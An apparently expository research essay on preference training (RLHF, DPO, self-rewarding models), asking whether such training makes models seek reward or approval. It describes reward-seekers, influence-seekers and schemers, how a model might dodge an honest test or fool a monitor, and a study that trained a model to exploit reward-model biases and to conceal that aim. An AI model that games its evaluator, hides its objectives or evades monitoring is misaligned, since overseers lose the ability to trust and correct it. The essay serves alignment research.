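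The motive the developer intended can be at a disadvantage. If raters reward flattery, a policy that aims to be honest with poets will score lower than any of the three in the table. Training could still produce such a policy, because it rarely pushes a model all the way to the highest possible reward. Current models keep many habits from pretraining, partly because they never try some behaviours that would score better. This account also leaves out what an AI system might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which could matter more as systems become more capable.

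### Fitness-seekers other than reward-seekers

Redwood Research argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several closely related motives. One model might want reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the return on its current action, which is the reward from that point on:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If a response receives a single score at the end and γ is 1, every token has the same return, so the two motives lead to the same behaviour. InstructGPT's per-token penalty separates the two motives slightly, because a late token's return excludes the penalties for earlier tokens. A third kind of model pursues influence over how the deployed system behaves, and would give up reward to get it.

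Differences in what models want affect how easily developers could notice the problem. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers give a model real control over its own weights and training inside a sealed environment, and truthfully tell it that it has this control. The test works only if the model believes them. A model that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, while one that wants influence should decline, because developers might not deploy a model that maximised its own reward.

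The approach could also backfire if developers keep training until a model passes, because they may end up with a reward-seeker that distrusts the offer, an influence-seeker or a schemer. Redwood Research presents these types as idealised cases and expects real motives to be less clear-cut.

A reward-seeker assigned to monitor another copy of itself would probably report misbehaviour, because covering for the copy could reduce its own reward and would not increase it. This is reassuring, but the monitoring might fail if the copy became capable enough to hide its actions from developers or manipulate the monitor.

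### What changes with DPO

The policy generates no responses during offline DPO, so it cannot reason about the grader, respond accordingly and have that reasoning reinforced by a high score. The toy model's p, the share of the policy's own responses that involve reasoning about reward, therefore has no direct counterpart. This may remove one way for a model to become reward-seeking, particularly if it writes out its reasoning. Offline DPO can directly strengthen only reasoning that appears in the stored responses, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning the policy produces.

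A DPO update strengthens whatever computations inside the network make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. An internal estimate of what raters like would do this well across thousands of pairs on different subjects. The policy could learn such an estimate without ever mentioning raters in its responses.

A model can estimate what raters will approve of without wanting their approval, just as a novelist can know what critics like and ignore it. DPO, however, connects the estimate to what the policy writes. If the policy later learned that raters' tastes had changed, it might update the estimate and change its reviews, as a model pursuing approval would. Or it might have stored the old tastes as fixed habits and keep writing the same way. The DPO loss would be the same for both policies if they gave the responses in the training data the same probabilities.

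A model that wants influence after deployment would have a similar incentive under RLHF and DPO, because developers still choose which model to release. A schemer would have less control over its training under offline DPO, because the stored pairs contain whatever the trainer put there. In reinforcement learning, a policy can keep a behaviour from being reinforced by never producing it. Online DPO uses fresh responses and an evaluator the model could try to please, so it should be closer to RLHF in this respect.

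### The case for avoiding reinforcement learning

*The Best Way to Align an LLM* (Dearnaley, 2025) argues that developers should stop using reinforcement learning for alignment because it sets a learner against a rater, and the learner will exploit any error that scores it too highly. A rater would have to be much smarter than the learner to prevent this, and nobody can build such a rater for the most capable models. The paper instead proposes including many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour in pretraining, then having the model generate only the good kind. Imitation training doesn't reward exploiting small flaws, so if 1% of the examples are bad, roughly 1% of the behaviour should be bad.

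Dearnaley classes DPO as fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but the reassurance about the 1% depends on the model matching its training data, which DPO doesn't aim to do, as likelihood displacement shows. DPO is closer to offline reinforcement learning as Dearnaley describes it, where the learner can exploit only the rating errors in a fixed dataset but may still go wrong once it produces its own responses. Offline DPO does over-optimise, so Dearnaley's argument favours imitation over both methods more clearly than it favours DPO over RLHF.

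The evidence that Dearnaley cites doesn't include reinforcement learning either. *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, compares a small model pretrained in the ordinary way with one pretrained on safety-labelled data. According to figures quoted in the discussion of Dearnaley's post, attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time against the ordinary model and 28.8% against the safety-pretrained one. Safety fine-tuning cut these rates to 1.6% and 0.7%, but further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems raised them to 38.8% and 23.0%. Safety pretraining helped at every stage, but both models lost most of the protection that safety fine-tuning had added.

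Several commenters objected to the broader argument. One argued that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the model has already produced, and that the model doesn't search for reward by default. Another thought that imitation could teach the same faults, because training on responses that raters like would teach a model to flatter people, much as RLHF does. This second objection is strong, since supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model sycophantic.

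A commenter also objected that advanced abilities may require reinforcement learning, so a plan to avoid it might amount to a plan not to build advanced AI. Dearnaley replied that a developer could use the rater to sort a large set of examples into good and bad, then train on those labels. The commenter answered that no such examples exist for a truly new task, such as founding an original and successful company.

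### A model trained to exploit its evaluator's biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward model's approval. They continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor.

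The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model with the same biases. They held out the other five. The model had read about these, but no training stage rewarded it for acting on them.

For each bias, the researchers measured the share of responses that exploited it, out of those that could have. Training on the documents barely changed this rate. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it had risen substantially for both the 47 trained biases and the five held-out ones. The rise on the held-out biases suggests that the model had learned more than 47 separate habits.

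A second test used biases that the model had never encountered. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a bias, such as reward models liking blocks of code. The model then had to answer a question about a different article. To check that it wasn't just following any suggestion, the researchers also attributed biases to others, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. Before training, the model treated reward models' preferences no differently from anyone else's. By the end of training, the gap between its use of reward models' biases and the others' had grown by 11 percentage points.

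Models trained without the documents exploited the biases much less. A version trained without SFT still learned to exploit reward models, although SFT helped by making the rewarded behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to find.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn a general tendency to do what it believes reward models rate highly, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces that tendency. The researchers told the model what its evaluator rated highly, then rewarded it for using that information on 47 subjects. Pretraining data for real models does include text about the failings of reward models, but nobody gives those models a list of what their evaluator rates highly.

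The tests also never made the model choose between approval and something else it had learned to do. A model might add chocolate to a recipe to get a high score, or because it has learned to play the role of an AI that exploits reward models. Both explanations fit the researchers' definition of an objective, which requires only that the model's behaviour be consistent with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones.

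### The replication with DPO

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the same kind of documents, but replaced SFT and reinforcement learning with DPO. They sampled six responses to each prompt, used a classifier to count how many biases each response exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They again held out five biases.

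Offline DPO also increased exploitation of the held-out biases, so a policy can learn to exploit biases it was never trained on even when nothing scores its outputs during training.

The result is weaker evidence that DPO gave the model a goal. Four of the six responses to each prompt came from a model that the researchers had instructed to maximise its reward model score. Their instructions also supplied the start of its hidden plan, which stated that this was its goal. These responses exploited more biases, so they probably made up most of the chosen ones, and the policy may have learned to imitate the character that wrote them. The version trained without SFT in the earlier study is useful here because it learned from scores without first imitating demonstrations.

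Llama showed a much weaker effect than Haiku on the test with new biases, which better separates a general aim from a memorised list. It became only slightly more likely to follow reward models' preferences than people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama may have learned to act on the biases described in its documents without learning to seek a reward model's approval more generally. The difference from Haiku could also be due to the model or the training data, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train Llama with reinforcement learning for comparison.

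Sheshadri and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the high-scoring responses. SFT made the model exploit the trained biases more, but exploit the held-out ones less than it had before post-training. They suggest that the decrease could come from how they filtered the data. If they missed some responses where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, SFT would have taught the model not to apply it. DPO would have been less affected, because it learns from the difference between two responses, and usually neither would have applied that bias.

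Asking these models about their aims has limited use. Both research teams also trained their models to hide what they were doing. Before this extra training, the model in the replication admitted under automated questioning to exploiting reward models. Afterwards it almost never admitted this, although it exploited the biases about as often. In the original study, three auditing teams with access to the training data discovered the objective, while a fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

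### An experiment that would separate the methods

A direct test would train an SFT model on documents about an evaluator's biases, then train copies of it using different methods. The evaluator would label one set of preference pairs, and the methods that need a reward model would use one fitted to those pairs. The prompts used to generate the responses should not tell the model to seek reward.

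| Training method | Responses | What the policy learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | Stored | Labels on the pairs |
| Distillation | Stored | Differences between reward model scores |
| Online DPO | Fresh | The reward model's choice between two responses |
| PPO | Fresh | The reward model's score for each response |

The researchers would compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model and at the same rate of exploiting the trained biases. Otherwise, a policy might seem uninterested in approval only because it had learned less.

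The tests should include held-out biases and new ones described in the prompt, with other people's preferences as a control. They should also reverse a bias that training rewarded. For example, a model rewarded for including chocolate in recipes could be told that the reward model now penalises it. A model acting from habit should keep adding chocolate, while one that pursues approval should stop. Repeating the test with the change attributed to a food critic would show whether the model was just following the latest instruction about chocolate. A credible offer of a high score for leaving a task unfinished would directly test whether the model fits the definition of a reward-seeker.

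If PPO and online DPO both produced more approval-seeking than the two methods that use stored responses, the likely cause would be training on the policy's own responses. If PPO and distillation produced the most instead, the numerical scores would be a better explanation. Similar levels of approval-seeking from all four would suggest that the preference pairs, together with what the model had read, were enough to produce it.

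The experiment would need to be fairly large. If policies exploit a bias about 30% of the time, the measured difference between two policies has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points with 100 prompts each and 2.9 points with 500. An 11-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts but clear with 500. Even 500 prompts would be too few if they covered only five biases, because a model tends to respond similarly to prompts that test the same bias. Marks and colleagues repeated their training with three different choices of held-out biases, and a comparison of methods should use at least that many.

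A second set of runs should leave out the documents, so that each policy could learn what the evaluator rewards from training alone. This would be closer to ordinary preference training, and the earlier results without documents suggest that any effect would be smaller and harder to detect.

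## Models that act as their own evaluator

In self-rewarding training, the policy labels its own responses and then trains on those labels, instead of getting them from an outside evaluator as in the experiment proposed above. The trainer doesn't have to collect many human judgements or fit a reward model. But if the policy overrates gushing reviews, training on its own labels will make it write more of them.

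### The self-rewarding loop

The standard version comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on example answers and example judgements, then ran two rounds of the following steps:

1. A separate chat model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each answer out of five, three times over, and the trainer averages the scores.
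4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal, and DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

The updated policy then writes and judges the answers in the next round. In another version, the trainer ranks the answers by their implicit reward instead of having the policy judge them. The reference must be an earlier model, because every implicit reward is zero when the policy and the reference model are the same.

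Nobody checks the labels during the loop, so information about what people want has to come from elsewhere, much of it from pretraining. The scoring instructions add a short set of written principles, and their wording strongly affects the model's judgements. Before any training as a judge, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs under the instructions that Yuan and colleagues chose, but on only 26.6% under a different five-point scale. Guessing would get 50%, so tied scores probably counted as errors. A developer can also write the principles out at length, as Anthropic did for constitutional AI.

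The example judgements used to train the model as a judge depend on human labels. Yuan and colleagues had a fine-tuned model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the judgements that matched the human ranking. Training on 1,630 of these raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two self-rewarding rounds then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7%. So about four fifths of the improvement came from examples checked against human rankings, and one fifth from the self-rewarding rounds.

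The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds, but its answers more than doubled in length. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues had expected little improvement on such tests, since the prompts they used had little to do with them.

### Two judges in one network

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of self-judgement with an external reward model. The external model was Skywork-Reward, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, partly on 2,000 judging examples, then ran three rounds of DPO with each source of labels, using 4,000 prompts per round. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

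| Source of labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written self-judgement | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Both internal judges, trained to agree | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

The external reward model beat both plain forms of self-reward, but it finished less than two points ahead of the implicit reward. Written self-judgement produced no net improvement.

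The written judge seems to have been too weak to help. It was right on about half of the RewardBench pairs that it managed to rank, no better than guessing. It also disagreed with the implicit reward on about half of the policy's own pairs. On those that the policy had just trained on, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the previous round's labels, so the disagreement rate of 48% to 50% means that the current judge would reverse about half of the previous judge's labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the later judge may have improved on the earlier one, but coin tosses would give about the same disagreement rate.

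With a stronger starting model, Mistral 7B Instruct, three rounds of written self-judgement raised the ordinary win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, because the answers had nearly doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues reported only ordinary win rates, so length may account for part of their improvement too.

Zhou and colleagues' own method trains the two internal judges to agree. For each pair of responses, it calculates each judge's probability that the first response is better. The written judge's probability is an average over two sets of instructions and both orders of the responses. When one judge is more than 70% confident, an extra loss moves the other's probability towards it. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the judges agree. After three rounds, the resulting model was nine points ahead of the one trained with the external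 reward model.

### Better judgement or a better fit

Zhou and colleagues suggest that distribution shift limited the external reward model, because it had learned from other models' responses and not from the policy's. That is plausible, but the two methods differ in more than their evaluator. The consistency method recalculates its labels at every training step, leaves out pairs on which the judges disagree and corrects for length in the later rounds. The external reward model labelled its pairs once per round, with no such filtering or length correction.

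The researchers removed the method's components one at a time for the final round, starting each run from a policy that two rounds of the full method had already brought to a win rate of 18.5%. The win rate rose to between 22.4% and 23.8%, compared with 24.9% for the full method, so no single component explains the gain.

Leaving out pairs on which two judges disagree can improve the labels even if neither judge gets better. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 58% of pairs and be right about 84% of those. If they always make the same errors, they will agree on every pair and still be right only 70% of the time. Training judges to agree could therefore make their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct.

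This doesn't seem to have happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the consistency method raised accuracy from round to round on the RewardBench pairs where the judges agreed, while ordinary self-rewarding training lowered it. RewardBench's responses don't come from the policy, so this is some evidence that the model's judgement improved on unfamiliar responses. But the pairs where the two judges agreed may be easier, and the comparison didn't include the external reward model.

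Zhou and colleagues had chosen the external model for its strong results on several benchmarks, so the 7-billion-parameter policy was probably not better at judging unfamiliar responses. The nine-point lead more likely came from a closer fit to the policy's current output and more careful selection of pairs. Researchers could check this by having people label pairs from each round and seeing which evaluator agreed with them more often.

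### The claim that pretrained models already contain a reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward model. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would make observed behaviour optimal. They prove that next-token training solves a version of this problem. The resulting reward for a complete response is

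reward = α × log π(y|x) + (a term that depends only on the prompt),

where α is a constant. The second term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the model simply prefers the response that it finds more probable. DPO's implicit reward, by contrast, measures how much more probable a response has become. The proof that this reward ranks responses well assumes that an expert wrote the training text, choosing better responses more often. That is a reasonable description of a good SFT dataset but a poor one of the web.

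On RM-Bench, this reward ranked 70.2% of pairs correctly without further training, compared with 70.1% for the best of the trained reward models compared, a version of Skywork-Reward. Although the overall scores were nearly equal, the results differed greatly between subjects.

| Evaluator | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own probabilities | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% |
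| Skywork-Reward | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% |

The model's own probabilities did better only on chat, and were little better than guessing on mathematics and code. They also came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model already trained on preferences, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone produces a good evaluator.

This evaluator's preferences also depend heavily on its instructions. Li and colleagues tested it on answers written for different professions. It picked the academic answer 76.9% of the time with instructions for academic work, but only 32.0% of the time with instructions for literature and art. So a pretrained model may be able to apply many different standards, depending on the prompt. This makes a developer's written principles more powerful, but it also means there is no single set of latent values to extract.

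### What happens when probability is the reward

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reward, keeping the evaluator fixed. The trained model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. According to their theory, a second round with a reward taken from the new policy would add nothing, because that policy is already optimal for its own reward.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a more gradual version. The reward is again the response's log-probability, but it is recalculated each round, with the current policy as the reference model. If the policy fits these rewards exactly with β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table applies this to the three reviews of the poem.

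| Response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the faults | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| Mixes praise and criticism | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Calls it wonderful | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

The policy becomes a stern critic because it criticised most often at the start. If it had gushed half the time, the same training would have made it gush 98% of the time. The training strengthens an existing habit, whether or not that habit is good.

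Rewarding a model for its most probable responses can help in mathematics if its most common answer is usually right, but it is riskier in writing. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the model drifted towards predictable, templated text. Their correction compares a model fine-tuned on good writing with the same model before fine-tuning, and gives extra reward to words that fine-tuning made more likely, unless they are already very probable. On a benchmark's literature and arts tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 63.1. Further training raised this to 64.6 with plain probability as the reward and to 67.8 with the corrected reward.

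Each training prompt came with a high-quality reference answer, which the researchers included in the group of responses that the policy learned from. These answers supplied some of the outside information that a reward model would normally provide, although the researchers describe the policy as improving without external supervision.

Written self-judgement has worked less well in mathematics. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning than in other subjects, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that existing methods of this kind perform poorly there. The second paper tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

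### Learning from responses without labels

A judge can also learn from unlabelled responses before it is trained on preferences. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a judge this way in *GRAM*, as a reward model separate from the policy. In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B learned to write two responses to each prompt, with no indication of which was better. In the second stage, it read a prompt with two responses and learned to answer "A" or "B" according to which one was labelled as better.

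The second stage also used label smoothing, which treats every label as if it had a 10% chance of being wrong. If z is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong letters, the loss is

loss = −log σ(z) + 0.1 × z.

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on large gaps. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where σ(z) is 0.9, so one-sided labels no longer push the gap towards infinity as they do in DPO.

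The table compares GRAM with other judges trained on the same 400,000 preference pairs. The last two columns show results on unfamiliar test sets.

| Judge | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Generative with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

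The unlabelled stage accounts for most of GRAM's lead over the ordinary generative judge. It used only the same 400,000 pairs with their labels hidden, so GRAM apparently benefited from learning what responses look like before learning which ones people prefer.

This knowledge carried over between subjects. After training on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, an ordinary reward model ranked 56.5% of test pairs correctly, while GRAM ranked 71.6% correctly. GRAM reached 67.4% even when the researchers removed everything related to summaries from its unlabelled training stage. However, the labels still determine which response counts as better.

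In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues train one model to answer and to judge answers at the same time, using preference pairs, open-ended instructions and reasoning problems with checkable answers. The preference pairs and checkable answers provide information that the model can't get by judging itself.

### Errors that the writer and the judge share

The main objection to self-rewarding training is that the model may make the same mistake when writing answers and when judging them. If it has learned to treat encouragement as always kind, it will write gushing reviews and give them five out of five. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reward itself for answers that are false or harmful but fit the patterns it has learned. Making the two internal judges agree wouldn't expose such an error, because both rely on the same network.

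Models seem to favour work like their own. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists a preference for similar models among the known biases of model judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output and sometimes more so.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar problem when it tested recent models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) introduced the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch holds the models to the standard it expects of people. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

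A model's general preference for its own work wouldn't distort the basic loop, because the policy writes all four answers and adding the same bonus to each leaves their order unchanged. The bias does harm if the model gives the largest bonus to the answer most typical of its own writing, or if a trainer adds human answers to the pool to correct the policy. In the second case, a judge with the bias that Epoch found would mark a better human answer as rejected, and DPO would then train the policy away from it.

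A separate reward model avoids this only if its errors differ from the policy's, which is less likely when the two share a base model. Li and colleagues suggest using the model's own reward for most of training and occasionally correcting it with feedback from people or fixed rules. Even a small set of human rankings would help reveal a shared error if it covered the subject the model was wrong about.

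### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

A preference label records which review won but not why. Teaching a model the reasons behind its principles is one way to supply more information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In an October 2026 update to the Spec, OpenAI said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter, since more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

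A reason may cover cases that the labels don't. For example, "honest criticism helps people improve" applies to code and contracts as well as poems, whereas labels on poetry reviews might teach the model only to mention a weak line.

In their self-rewarding experiments, Yuan and colleagues added judging examples to a model's training data, each with a written justification and a score. This made the model a much better judge but had almost no effect on its own answers, which won 30.5% of comparisons against those of a model trained without the examples and lost 30.9%. So a model can learn to explain what makes an answer good without writing better answers. Its answers improved only after it was trained with DPO on its own judgements.

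The experiment with invented reward model biases is more encouraging, although it aimed to produce bad behaviour. The documents describing the biases had little effect until training rewarded the model for exploiting some of those biases. The documents then seem to have helped the model generalise to exploiting the rest. Explaining a developer's principles to a model might similarly help it generalise from training examples to cases they don't cover.

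Reasons can also help an evaluator, as they did for Ye and Benton's graders. *GRAM-R²* extends GRAM by training reward models to reason about their judgements. However, an evaluator can improve in this way without the policy learning to act on those reasons.

A trainer could compare reasons with labels directly by training two copies of one SFT model on the same preference pairs and adding written reasons for only one copy. The pairs would all concern poems, and the tests would cover code reviews, contracts and business plans. The pairs should include some poems for which the reason and the usual label conflict, such as a child's first poem, where encouragement might help more than a list of faults. The test should score the reviews the model writes, because a model could recite the reasons accurately and still praise work too much.
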